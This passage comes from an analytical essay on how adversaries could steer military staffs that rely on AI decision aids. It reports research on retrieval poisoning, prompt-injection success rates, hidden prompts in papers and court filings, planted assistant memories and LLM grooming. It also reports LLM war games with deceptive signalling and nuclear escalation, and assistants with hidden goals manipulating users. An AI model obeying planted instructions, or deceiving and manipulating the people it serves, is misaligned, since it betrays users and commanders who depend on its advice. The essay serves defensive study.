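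The size of the database gave little protection because the search discards nearly all of it. The system retrieved five passages per question, so five planted texts could fill every place and leave the model no genuine evidence. *GuardRAG* (2026), which proposes a defence, retrieves ten passages so that five planted texts cannot crowd out everything else. But crowding does not fully explain why these attacks work, since *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed the attacker only one planted text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

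Researchers were still working on the problem in late 2026. *GuardRAG* tests three published attacks on six language models, and *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) concludes that reranking weakens poisoning but does not stop it.

These success rates probably overstate the danger to a headquarters. *GuardRAG* counts an attack as successful if the wrong answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the response mentions it only to reject it. The test questions also have short factual answers that a single passage can supply, whereas an assistant judging where the enemy will attack would have to weigh many reports, of which the forgery would be only one.

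### How often injected instructions work

AI companies now publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The Decoder gives the figures for Opus 4.5 in *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and covers Opus 5 in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. VentureBeat gives the figures for Opus 4.6 and also covers Opus 4.8. TechRepublic covers OpenAI's model in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

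| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, 63% with 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% with one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Writing code | 7.03% of single attempts, 2.09% with safeguards |
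| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and similar material | 3.77% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 web-browsing scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |

The tests differ too much for a ranking, but they show that an attack's success depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while writing code, but more than one in six succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. A low attack success rate in one kind of work is therefore weak evidence that a decision aid doing another kind will resist attacks.

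Repeated attempts also help the attacker, though less than the success rate for a single attempt would suggest. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 99 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 63 per cent, which suggests that attacks almost always fail on some tasks and succeed fairly easily on others. An initiator who found a vulnerable task could target it again. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since these tests.

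In a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran with AI companies and British and American government institutes, attackers had to hijack an AI agent and keep the user from noticing. The concealment brings this closer to reflexive control, because a staff that notices an injection will distrust the answer. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and no model withstood them all. The initiator in the brigade example would also have to get the assistant to produce a slanted recommendation that reads like ordinary staff work.

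### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Authors who submit a paper to a journal or conference want it accepted, and some reviewers ask a language model to assess it. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to such models in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts on a public preprint server that month. Some of the prompts were simple instructions to give a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the evaluation.

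Some people defended the prompts as a trap for reviewers who were using AI against the rules. The study rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap would work just as well if it made the model insert an odd but harmless phrase.

Eighteen is a small number for a large archive, but the count misses any author who removed the prompt before posting. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) shows how this could happen. Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in published research, found an instruction in a preprint's figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The journal version did not contain it.

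*ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025) found that instructions hidden in uploaded papers could manipulate AI reviewers, using an attack refined over repeated trials. But an author may not need hidden instructions. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded papers' abstracts without changing the science. The strongest version succeeded about 38 per cent of the time, and more than half the time when the original verdict was "reject". It raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The attacker did not need to know which model would review the paper, and the attack took about five minutes and cost about a dollar for a ten-page paper.

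A reworded abstract is a true signal tailored to its target. It contains no false claims or instructions, so fact-checkers and injection filters have nothing to detect. Gal warns that inflated reviews could push editors towards acceptance, though the scores measure only the AI's assessment.

In 2025 Elsevier banned AI from peer review, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. In November 2026 Taylor & Francis retracted a published paper that contained a hidden prompt, and Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher found a breach of its editorial policies. CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, is openly introducing AI into its review process. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of several tools in which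 people remain responsible for the reviews. This keeps people accountable for bad decisions, but it protects against manipulation only if the reviewers read the papers closely themselves.

Masnick and Moody's *prompt injection*, a page of posts on the website Techdirt, describes the same trick in an August 2026 court case. A plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in court filings, was caught and then hid more. The Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned a year earlier that summarising software reads all the text in a file, including white letters on a white background. Some lawyers then tested several models and found that only some flagged the hidden text.

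### Planted memories

A hidden prompt in a paper affects one review, but an instruction that gets into an assistant's memory can affect its answers for months. Many assistants keep such a memory, a set of notes about the user that they consult in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies exploiting this to win customers. Their websites had a button for summarising the page with AI, which opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Along with the request for a summary was an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

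Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and identified 50 distinct prompts of this kind ("over 50" in the announcement's opening) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and financial services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software made the technique easy to copy.

This is an attempt at reflexive control, and the decision the company wants is a purchase. The planted note tampers with the target's filter by changing which sources the assistant trusts. The company also doesn't have to guess when the customer will ask or in what words. In a headquarters, a planted note that an informant is reliable could similarly damage every later answer that draws on that informant.

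Microsoft counted attempts, however, and doesn't report how many people received a biased recommendation or acted on one. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported in its assistant, Copilot.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

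The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, is the largest suspected attempt to influence assistants through what they read. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, counted up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, compared with about 6,000 in 2024, according to Pulse-Z. Few people seem to read these articles. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Some researchers therefore suspect that the articles are meant to enter AI systems' training data or turn up in chatbots' searches, a tactic they call "LLM grooming", after large language models.

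In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33 per cent of answers. A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found a rate of 5 per cent. The study put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times from each of two cities. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site, but only four used such a site to support the claim.

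Much of the gap comes from the questions and the scoring. Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion article, says that NewsGuard worded two-thirds of its prompts to provoke falsehoods or present them as fact. It also says that NewsGuard counted answers as disinformation even when they warned that a claim was unverified. NewsGuard did not release its full set of prompts, so nobody else can rescore the answers. Alyukov and colleagues published their prompts and counted an answer only if it confirmed the false claim. They also mixed three kinds of question, so readers can see where the Pravda citations came from.

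| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five adapted from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five on details found in Pravda stories but too obscure for fact-checkers | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have published little about, so a search returns whatever exists. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all types of question.

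That inference is weak. A planted page has to outrank other pages in the search, so even a successful network would show up mostly where it had little competition. Data voids and deliberate planting can work together, and the study notes that someone can create a void artificially. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD investigation of chatbots that cite Russian state media, also refers to research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes false stories that spread through fringe outlets until chatbots repeat them, and treats deliberate grooming as a separate cause.

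The study makes a good case that ordinary users seldom meet these falsehoods, because they would have to ask a very specific question on a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards would then have to fail. A later informal test from November 2025, published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), supports this. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checkers. Developers have since replaced the chatbots used in all these tests.

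Unlike ordinary users, however, intelligence officers routinely ask very specific questions about poorly covered topics. An officer who asks what stands beside a certain river ford may find only three genuine reports in the document store, so adding one forged report could make it a quarter of the evidence.

### Threats and signals in simulated crises

An initiator can also try to influence an assistant's advice through open statements and actions. Ionov's methods included ultimatums and shows of force, and a staff might well ask a language model how to respond to them. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early experiment in which five models played nations in a simulated 14-day crisis. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and sometimes to nuclear weapons.

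*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied signals in more detail. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options up to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of them.

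Threats seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which ranged from alerts and posturing upwards. When a side used tactical nuclear weapons or went further, the figure fell to 18 per cent. An initiator would have much better odds of provoking a target like this into escalating than of making it retreat.

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest move they chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. An AI adviser with the same tendency might never include a concession in the options it gives a commander.

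The models could also be misled by an opponent whose signals were reliable at low stakes but less so at higher ones. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. In the middle range, around the threshold for using nuclear weapons, it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents had this record in memory but did not adapt.

GPT-5.2 surprised Gemini in a different way. In one game it held back for 18 turns, sometimes threatening more than it carried out. In turn 19, with a deadline approaching, it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents then turned into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of empty threats. In another game, Gemini wrote that such "crying wolf" could hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. Payne leaves open whether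 GPT-5.2 built up its reputation on purpose. It would have to have done so for this to count as reflexive control, but an initiator could deliberately produce the same record.

Deadlines seemed to strongly affect which models won. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games against the other models but six of its eight games with a time limit, while Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. If time pressure explains much of the change, an initiator could alter a model's advice just by making a crisis look urgent, which is Ionov's method of changing the decision time.

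These models played leaders in a contest that one side had to win, and a model that advises a person might behave differently. Payne notes that an earlier study did compare models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

The language and framing of a question may also affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game between two fictional countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. The researchers kept the earlier moves identical, so that any difference in the final round came from the language of the prompt. The paper's title suggests that prompts in Japanese made a strike less likely. Several models also refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons,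 but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Two officers with the same model and the same evidence could therefore get different advice if they asked differently. An initiator rarely controls how an enemy staff words its questions, which makes the target harder to steer.

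## From the machine's recommendation to the human's choice

Suppose the forged reports have worked, and the decision aid now recommends sending the reserve brigade north. The commander can still refuse. Automation bias makes him more likely to accept, but people also show algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. An initiator has to know which tendency to expect.

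### Who gives way to the machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of a military aircraft and decided whether it was their own country's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more under a time limit. In most of these, participants answered, saw an aid's answer, and could then keep or change their own. The researchers described the aid as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether its answer was right.

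People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure understates the aid's influence, because the advice was random and agreed with people about half the time. If nobody changed an answer that the aid agreed with, people changed their answers in 46 per cent of disagreements. The table shows which factors mattered when the aid was an AI.

| Condition | How often people changed their answers |
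|---|---|
| Background in AI (knowledge, familiarity and experience) | 20% with the least, 25% in the middle, 16% with the most |
| Score in the practice rounds | Over 25% with none right, 18% with all right |
| Aid described as extensively tested, not still in testing | 1.7 percentage points more often |
| Harder rounds, compared with easier ones | 3.5 percentage points more often |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the first row to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The description of the aid's testing mainly influenced people who already had above-average trust in AI.

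An initiator might therefore prefer a staff that has recently got used to AI but doesn't yet know its faults. But all the factors in the researchers' model together explained only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in how people responded to AI advice, so an officer's training record is a poor predictor of whether he will accept a particular recommendation.

### Random advice about simulated strikes

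In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the stakes seem higher. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked as enemy and four as civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall whether it was enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said it could be wrong.

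| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept their identification when it agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Online, people changed their identifications in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. People's doubt about their first answer mattered more. Those who gave way had rated their confidence in it at about 50 per cent on average, compared with about 66 per cent for those who held firm.

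Giving way was not necessarily foolish. Suppose someone who is right 65 per cent of the time believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, and that the two make mistakes independently. When they disagree, the odds that the robot is right are

(0.80 × 0.35) / (0.20 × 0.65) ≈ 2.2,

or about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 68 per cent. The participants' mistake was to credit the robot with an ability it didn't have. Online, they rated its skill at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

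They also had little chance of finding out, because nobody told them which answers were right. A robot with 80 per cent accuracy would have disagreed with such a person in about five of the 12 trials, and a random robot in six. A commander with a new decision aid may be in a similar position if he seldom learns whether its past recommendations were right.

Participants were less willing to reverse an identification if they had first judged the target to be civilian, so in this experiment it was easier to talk people out of a strike than into one. When the robot's random advice agreed with participants' initial judgment, their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points. If an initiator's false recommendation matches the commander's own hunch, it may make the commander sure enough to act.

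Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military target identification and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise. The task also tested impressions that were only seconds old, and a belief an officer has held about the enemy for years is probably harder to change.

### Results with cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the survey group 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

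The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an aid described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the matched public sample barely distinguished between the two. Considering how well an aid has been tested is normally a good habit, but an initiator who could falsify the test record or confidence score on the screen might have more influence over careful users, because they take that information into account.

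The experiment doesn't prove that military training made the difference. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, the public had answered three years earlier, and the cadets knew more about AI from the start. They were also students who hadn't yet commanded anyone in war.

The kind of advice may matter as much as the person receiving it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted a robot adviser's moral judgement. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another thought the robot was useful for intelligence but not for advice. This suggests an initiator would do better to falsify a fact, such as where the tanks are, and leave the commander to draw the moral conclusion.

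### Time pressure and overload

These experiments provide limited evidence about time pressure. The harder rounds in the aircraft task combined a shorter time limit with a completely hidden feature, so it is unclear which of the two made people rely on the aid. Horowitz and Kahn considered the effect of time limits well established by earlier research and did not test it separately. *Position* also lists time sensitivity among the main influences on reliance, along with trust and the risk of the task.

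Workload should matter, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an officer needs four minutes to check a recommendation against the original images, so he can check 15 an hour. Each check has an 80 per cent chance of catching a forgery. If ten recommendations arrive each hour, he checks them all, and a forged one has a 20 per cent chance of getting through.

Now the initiator stages enough activity to raise the number to 30 an hour. The officer can check only half of them. If he approves the rest unchecked, a forgery gets through with a probability of

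0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6,

or 60 per cent. The initiator has tripled its chances without improving the forgery. If the officer instead rejects everything he can't check, the forgery's chance falls to 10 per cent, but he also rejects half of the true warnings. To steer him by overload, the initiator therefore has to know which of these rules he follows when he runs out of time.

Witnesses at a US congressional hearing in September 2026 raised a similar concern, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In the example, the officer approves every recommendation that goes ahead, but he has looked into only half of them.

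### Explanations tailored to the reader

Many AI decision aids explain their recommendations, for example by showing how much each piece of evidence counted. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) tested whether an attacker could steer people by changing only the explanation. The four tasks were guessing whether someone earns more than $50,000, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, judging whether a text is biased, and judging whether a text is toxic.

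Like the Dezfouli experiments, the attack began with a model of human choices. Li and Yin recorded between 42 and 80 people per task and trained a small neural network, *H*, to predict their decisions from the case *x*, the AI's recommendation *y* and the explanation *e*. It was right 65 to 79 per cent of the time. They then searched for a new explanation *e*′ that solves

minimise *L*(*H*(*x*, *y*, *e*′), *t*) subject to *e*′ still supporting *y*,

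where *t* is the decision the attacker wants and *L* measures how far the predicted decision is from it. The recommendation itself stayed the same, and the attacker did not need access to the AI that produced it.

Suppose the aid recommends sending the brigade north and gives bridging vehicles a weight of +0.4, radio traffic +0.3 and fuel deliveries −0.2. The weights add up to +0.5, which favours the north. An attacker could display +0.9, +0.1 and −0.1 instead. The total still favours the north, but an officer who trusts vehicle sightings and distrusts radio traffic now sees a much stronger case for going there.

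In the experiment, Li and Yin chose target decisions that would make people treat groups unfairly, such as judging men to be high earners and women low earners. New participants, between 65 and 92 per task, saw the manipulated explanations, and others saw standard ones. The manipulation significantly increased one of two measures of unfairness in the income, reoffending and bias tasks, but the evidence was marginal in the toxicity task. Participants rated the manipulated explanations as no less transparent or useful than the standard ones.

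This is close to reflexive control, because the attacker picked a decision for each case and people made that decision themselves without noticing anything odd. But the results are averages over groups, and the effect varied with the task and the measure, so they don't show that an attacker could count on a particular person making a particular choice. Li and Yin also used the method to help people, and it improved accuracy in three of the four tasks.

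Language models can write much richer explanations. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on, which was the explanation in about 65 per cent of cases.

| Basis for trust | Average trust in right answers | Average trust in wrong answers |
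|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Their own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

People who went by the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Relying on their own knowledge helped, but people did so in only about a fifth of the cases with wrong answers. The most persuasive explanations resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone, while flattery and emotional appeals were generally less persuasive. People also trusted wrong answers more when the questions were harder. But the study measured reported trust rather than choices, and few people would keep using an aid that was wrong three times out of four.

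### Assistants with a hidden goal

An assistant that holds a conversation can adapt to each objection. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to talk through hypothetical choices with one of three assistants. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. The first assistant tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering people to a harmful option, such as an unnecessarily expensive product. The third had the same kind of goal and a list of psychological tactics.

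| Assistant | Moved to a harmful option, financial choices | Moved to a harmful option, emotional choices |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The financial figures come from the paper's detailed results. In the abstract, the figures are 35.8 per cent for the helpful assistant and 62.3 per cent for the one with only a hidden goal, a somewhat smaller but still large difference.

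The tactics did not lead more people to harmful options, and they may have made people more suspicious of the assistant. In the financial choices, 28.9 per cent of people who faced the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 per cent of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal. Most people still called both assistants helpful.

The table overstates the evidence for reflexive control because it counts a move to any of the three harmful options, not just the one the assistant was promoting. People's ratings of the promoted option also rose, with small to medium effects. These results may not carry over to a staff officer's decisions, since participants lost no money by choosing badly and a staff officer has colleagues and other sources to consult.

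Even so, a group may not be safe. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), teams of three people answered trivia questions with a secretly hostile AI assistant. The assistant learned to predict how the team's trust in it changed over time and used those predictions to harm the group's decisions. The attack worked with both of the trust models tested.

### Making the target reject good advice

The initiator may instead want the commander to ignore the aid. Suppose the aid identifies the direction of an attack correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the commander alone does so 60 per cent of the time. If he ignores the aid, his accuracy falls by 30 percentage points. To do the same damage by forgery, the initiator would have to turn a third of the aid's correct recommendations into wrong ones that the commander accepts.

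In 2023, Lu, Li and colleagues studied how to time errors to destroy trust (*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*). They asked 225 people to identify birds in photographs with help from an image model that was normally 96 per cent accurate. In the first 16 tasks, they altered five images so that the model got them wrong. They chose the five at random for some people, and for others chose birds that people usually felt sure about. The last ten tasks contained no attacks, and the model was right every time.

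People who had seen errors on the easy birds agreed with the model less often in those last ten tasks. The choice of images explained about 2 per cent of the variation in agreement, a statistically significant but small effect. Their reported trust also fell slightly more, though the evidence for this was weaker. How often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it did not differ significantly. Every group had faced attacks, so the experiment can't show how much the errors reduced trust in total.

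The result makes sense because people judge an unfamiliar adviser by the questions they can answer themselves. In the brigade example, the initiator could make the aid mislabel a well-known church as a missile launcher a few days before the attack. The error would do no direct harm, but it might lead the staff to dismiss a correct warning about the south. *Position* extends this idea to attacks timed to a person's changing trust, though it tested them only in simulations.

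Distrust of a machine can lead to deaths even when no attacker has provoked it. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

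It is harder to say how common such rejection is. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which people had already answered correctly and so had no need to change their answer. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, offer better evidence of a link between trust and misuse. They reduced inappropriate reliance among laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses by adapting the aid's explanations to the user's current trust.

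The initiator may only need to delay the decision. Suppose the aid detects the southern attack eight hours ahead and the brigade needs six hours to get there, which leaves the staff two hours to verify the warning. If recent errors have made the staff cautious and they take three hours, the brigade arrives an hour late, even though everyone now believes the warning. Ionov's method of changing the enemy's decision time can therefore mean slowing a decision as well as rushing it.

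In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned that AI-enabled deception threatens future operations and makes a large conflict more likely. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, also reports that officials consider the information environment already "much less transparent" and expect AI to make it worse. A commander in these conditions has good reason to hesitate even over true reports.

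Spreading doubt about the aid is reflexive control only if the initiator knows what the target will do without it. If a standing plan keeps the brigade in the north, a commander who ignores the aid will probably leave it there, as the initiator wants. But if he has no plan, he may guess right and move it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The main published explanations describe an outdated record that passed through the targeting process without an adequate check, and none involves deliberate deception.

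The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review that had not been released. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the review found flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The cuts had weakened the office responsible for protecting civilians, and the military relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours. The Ukrainian news site Focus, which also summarises Bloomberg's report, names the system as Maven.

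Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, writes that the basic problem was that the site had changed but the military's record of it had not been adequately updated. Some people in the military may have known about the risk. According to Σγούρδου (2026) in HuffPost Greece, CNN reported in July that US military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the database.

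The role of AI is still in dispute. Public debate began within weeks, when *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Erfan's headline blames AI outright, but the article lists it as one of several causes. An old record can also mislead human analysts, and the ignored warnings were a human failure. Until the Pentagon releases its review, outsiders can't check how much weight investigators gave to each cause, or whether a slower process would have caught the error.

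Reports also differ on the number of deaths. Erfan gives more than 150, including at least 123 children, and notes totals as high as 175, while HuffPost Greece's headline refers to 168 schoolgirls. Responsibility was disputed from early on, because President Donald Trump publicly blamed Iran long before the investigation was finished.

If the accounts of the outdated record are right, a false input led to a lethal action even though nobody had designed it to persuade anyone. A planted record might have the same effect, but an initiator would first have to get it into a database that the enemy maintains. Exploiting records that are already outdated would avoid that difficulty. An initiator that knew which old entries the enemy still trusted could move a command post out of a listed building and let the enemy fire its missiles at the empty building.

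## What earlier deceptions teach about defence

The record behind the Minab strike was out of date, and checking the site again might have shown this. Targets of deliberate deception have often failed to make a similar check when they could have. The Germans in 1944 and the Israelis in 1973 faced skilled deceivers, while the Soviet leaders of the early 1980s and the Russian leaders of 2022 largely misled themselves, through habits that an initiator could also exploit.

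### Fortitude: many reports with one author

In the spring of 1944 the Allies were preparing to land in Normandy and wanted German forces to stay near Calais. In Operation Fortitude South, they showed the Germans a largely fictional army group under General George Patton in south-east England, apparently waiting to cross the Channel at its narrowest point. A companion plan, Fortitude North, simulated a threat to Norway.

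German analysts could see several kinds of source agreeing with each other. Agents in Britain reported on camps, convoys and shoulder badges. Allied radio operators sent the messages that real divisions would have sent. Dummy landing craft lay in harbours facing the supposed invasion target.

In fact, the Allies controlled all of them. MI5, the British security service, had caught the German agents in Britain and turned the useful ones. Its officers decided what these agents reported. John Masterman, who chaired the committee that supervised this Double-Cross system, later wrote that the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". The star agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard code-named Garbo. The Germans believed he had 27 sub-agents, but he and his MI5 case officer had invented them all.

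Garbo built up trust with true information that came too late to help the Germans. Early on 6 June, MI5 let him radio a warning that the invasion fleet had sailed, but the German station in Madrid was not listening at the agreed time. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come at Calais. The report reached Hitler's headquarters, and an armoured division ordered to Normandy stayed back. Historians disagree about how much this message contributed, because German commanders had their own reasons to fear a landing at Calais.

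The British could also read the German intelligence service's coded radio messages, so they saw which of Garbo's reports its officers in Madrid passed on to Berlin and how Berlin assessed them. If the Germans doubted part of the story, MI5 could repair it in the next report.

The Germans could have started by asking what their agents had in common. All of them worked in a country whose police could arrest them, and their German controllers seldom or never met them. The Germans could have tested them by asking about something that German aircraft had already photographed and the British would want to hide, though Allied fighters made reconnaissance flights difficult. They could also have checked whether each agent's reports arrived in time to be useful, and suspected any agent whose most important true reports were always late.

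Roger Hesketh, one of the deception's planners, compared the Allied messages with captured German records after the war. He concluded that the agents had done most of the persuading and that the dummy craft and fake radio traffic had contributed little. If he was right, the Germans relied mainly on one kind of source, which MI5 controlled. The German officers who ran the agents also had little incentive to expose them, since their reputations depended on Garbo and his colleagues.

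### October 1973: an attack that looked like an exercise

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israel had watched the Egyptian army gather along the Suez Canal for days, but Israeli military intelligence concluded that the troops were there for the annual autumn exercise Egypt had announced.

The Egyptians had prepared Israel to think so. They had repeatedly held exercises near the canal and called up reservists, then sent them home. In the spring of 1973 Israel took costly precautions against an attack that did not come. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had considered war unlikely, and the quiet summer seemed to prove him right.

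Israeli analysts also firmly believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range bombers or missiles that could threaten Israel's airfields and cities, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. People later called this belief "the concept". It had a sound basis, because Egyptian leaders had thought this way. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without waiting for those weapons. His army would cross the canal and stay under cover of its anti-aircraft missiles.

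Israel already believed war was unlikely because it held to the concept, so Egypt only had to supply an innocent explanation for what Israel could see. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote in the first days of October that the exercise might be cover for a real attack. His superior did not pass the assessment on. On the night of 4 October, Israel learned that the families of Soviet advisers were hurriedly leaving Egypt and Syria. Zeira's analysts had no good explanation for this, but still rated war improbable.

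The concept was a claim about the conditions under which Egypt would fight, so Israeli analysts could have checked whether it was still true by asking what Sadat might hope to gain from a war without the missing weapons. They could also have looked for differences between this exercise and earlier ones. They could no longer tell an exercise from an attack just by seeing troops at the canal, because Egypt had made sure that both looked the same.

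### RYAN: a warning system that asked for alarm

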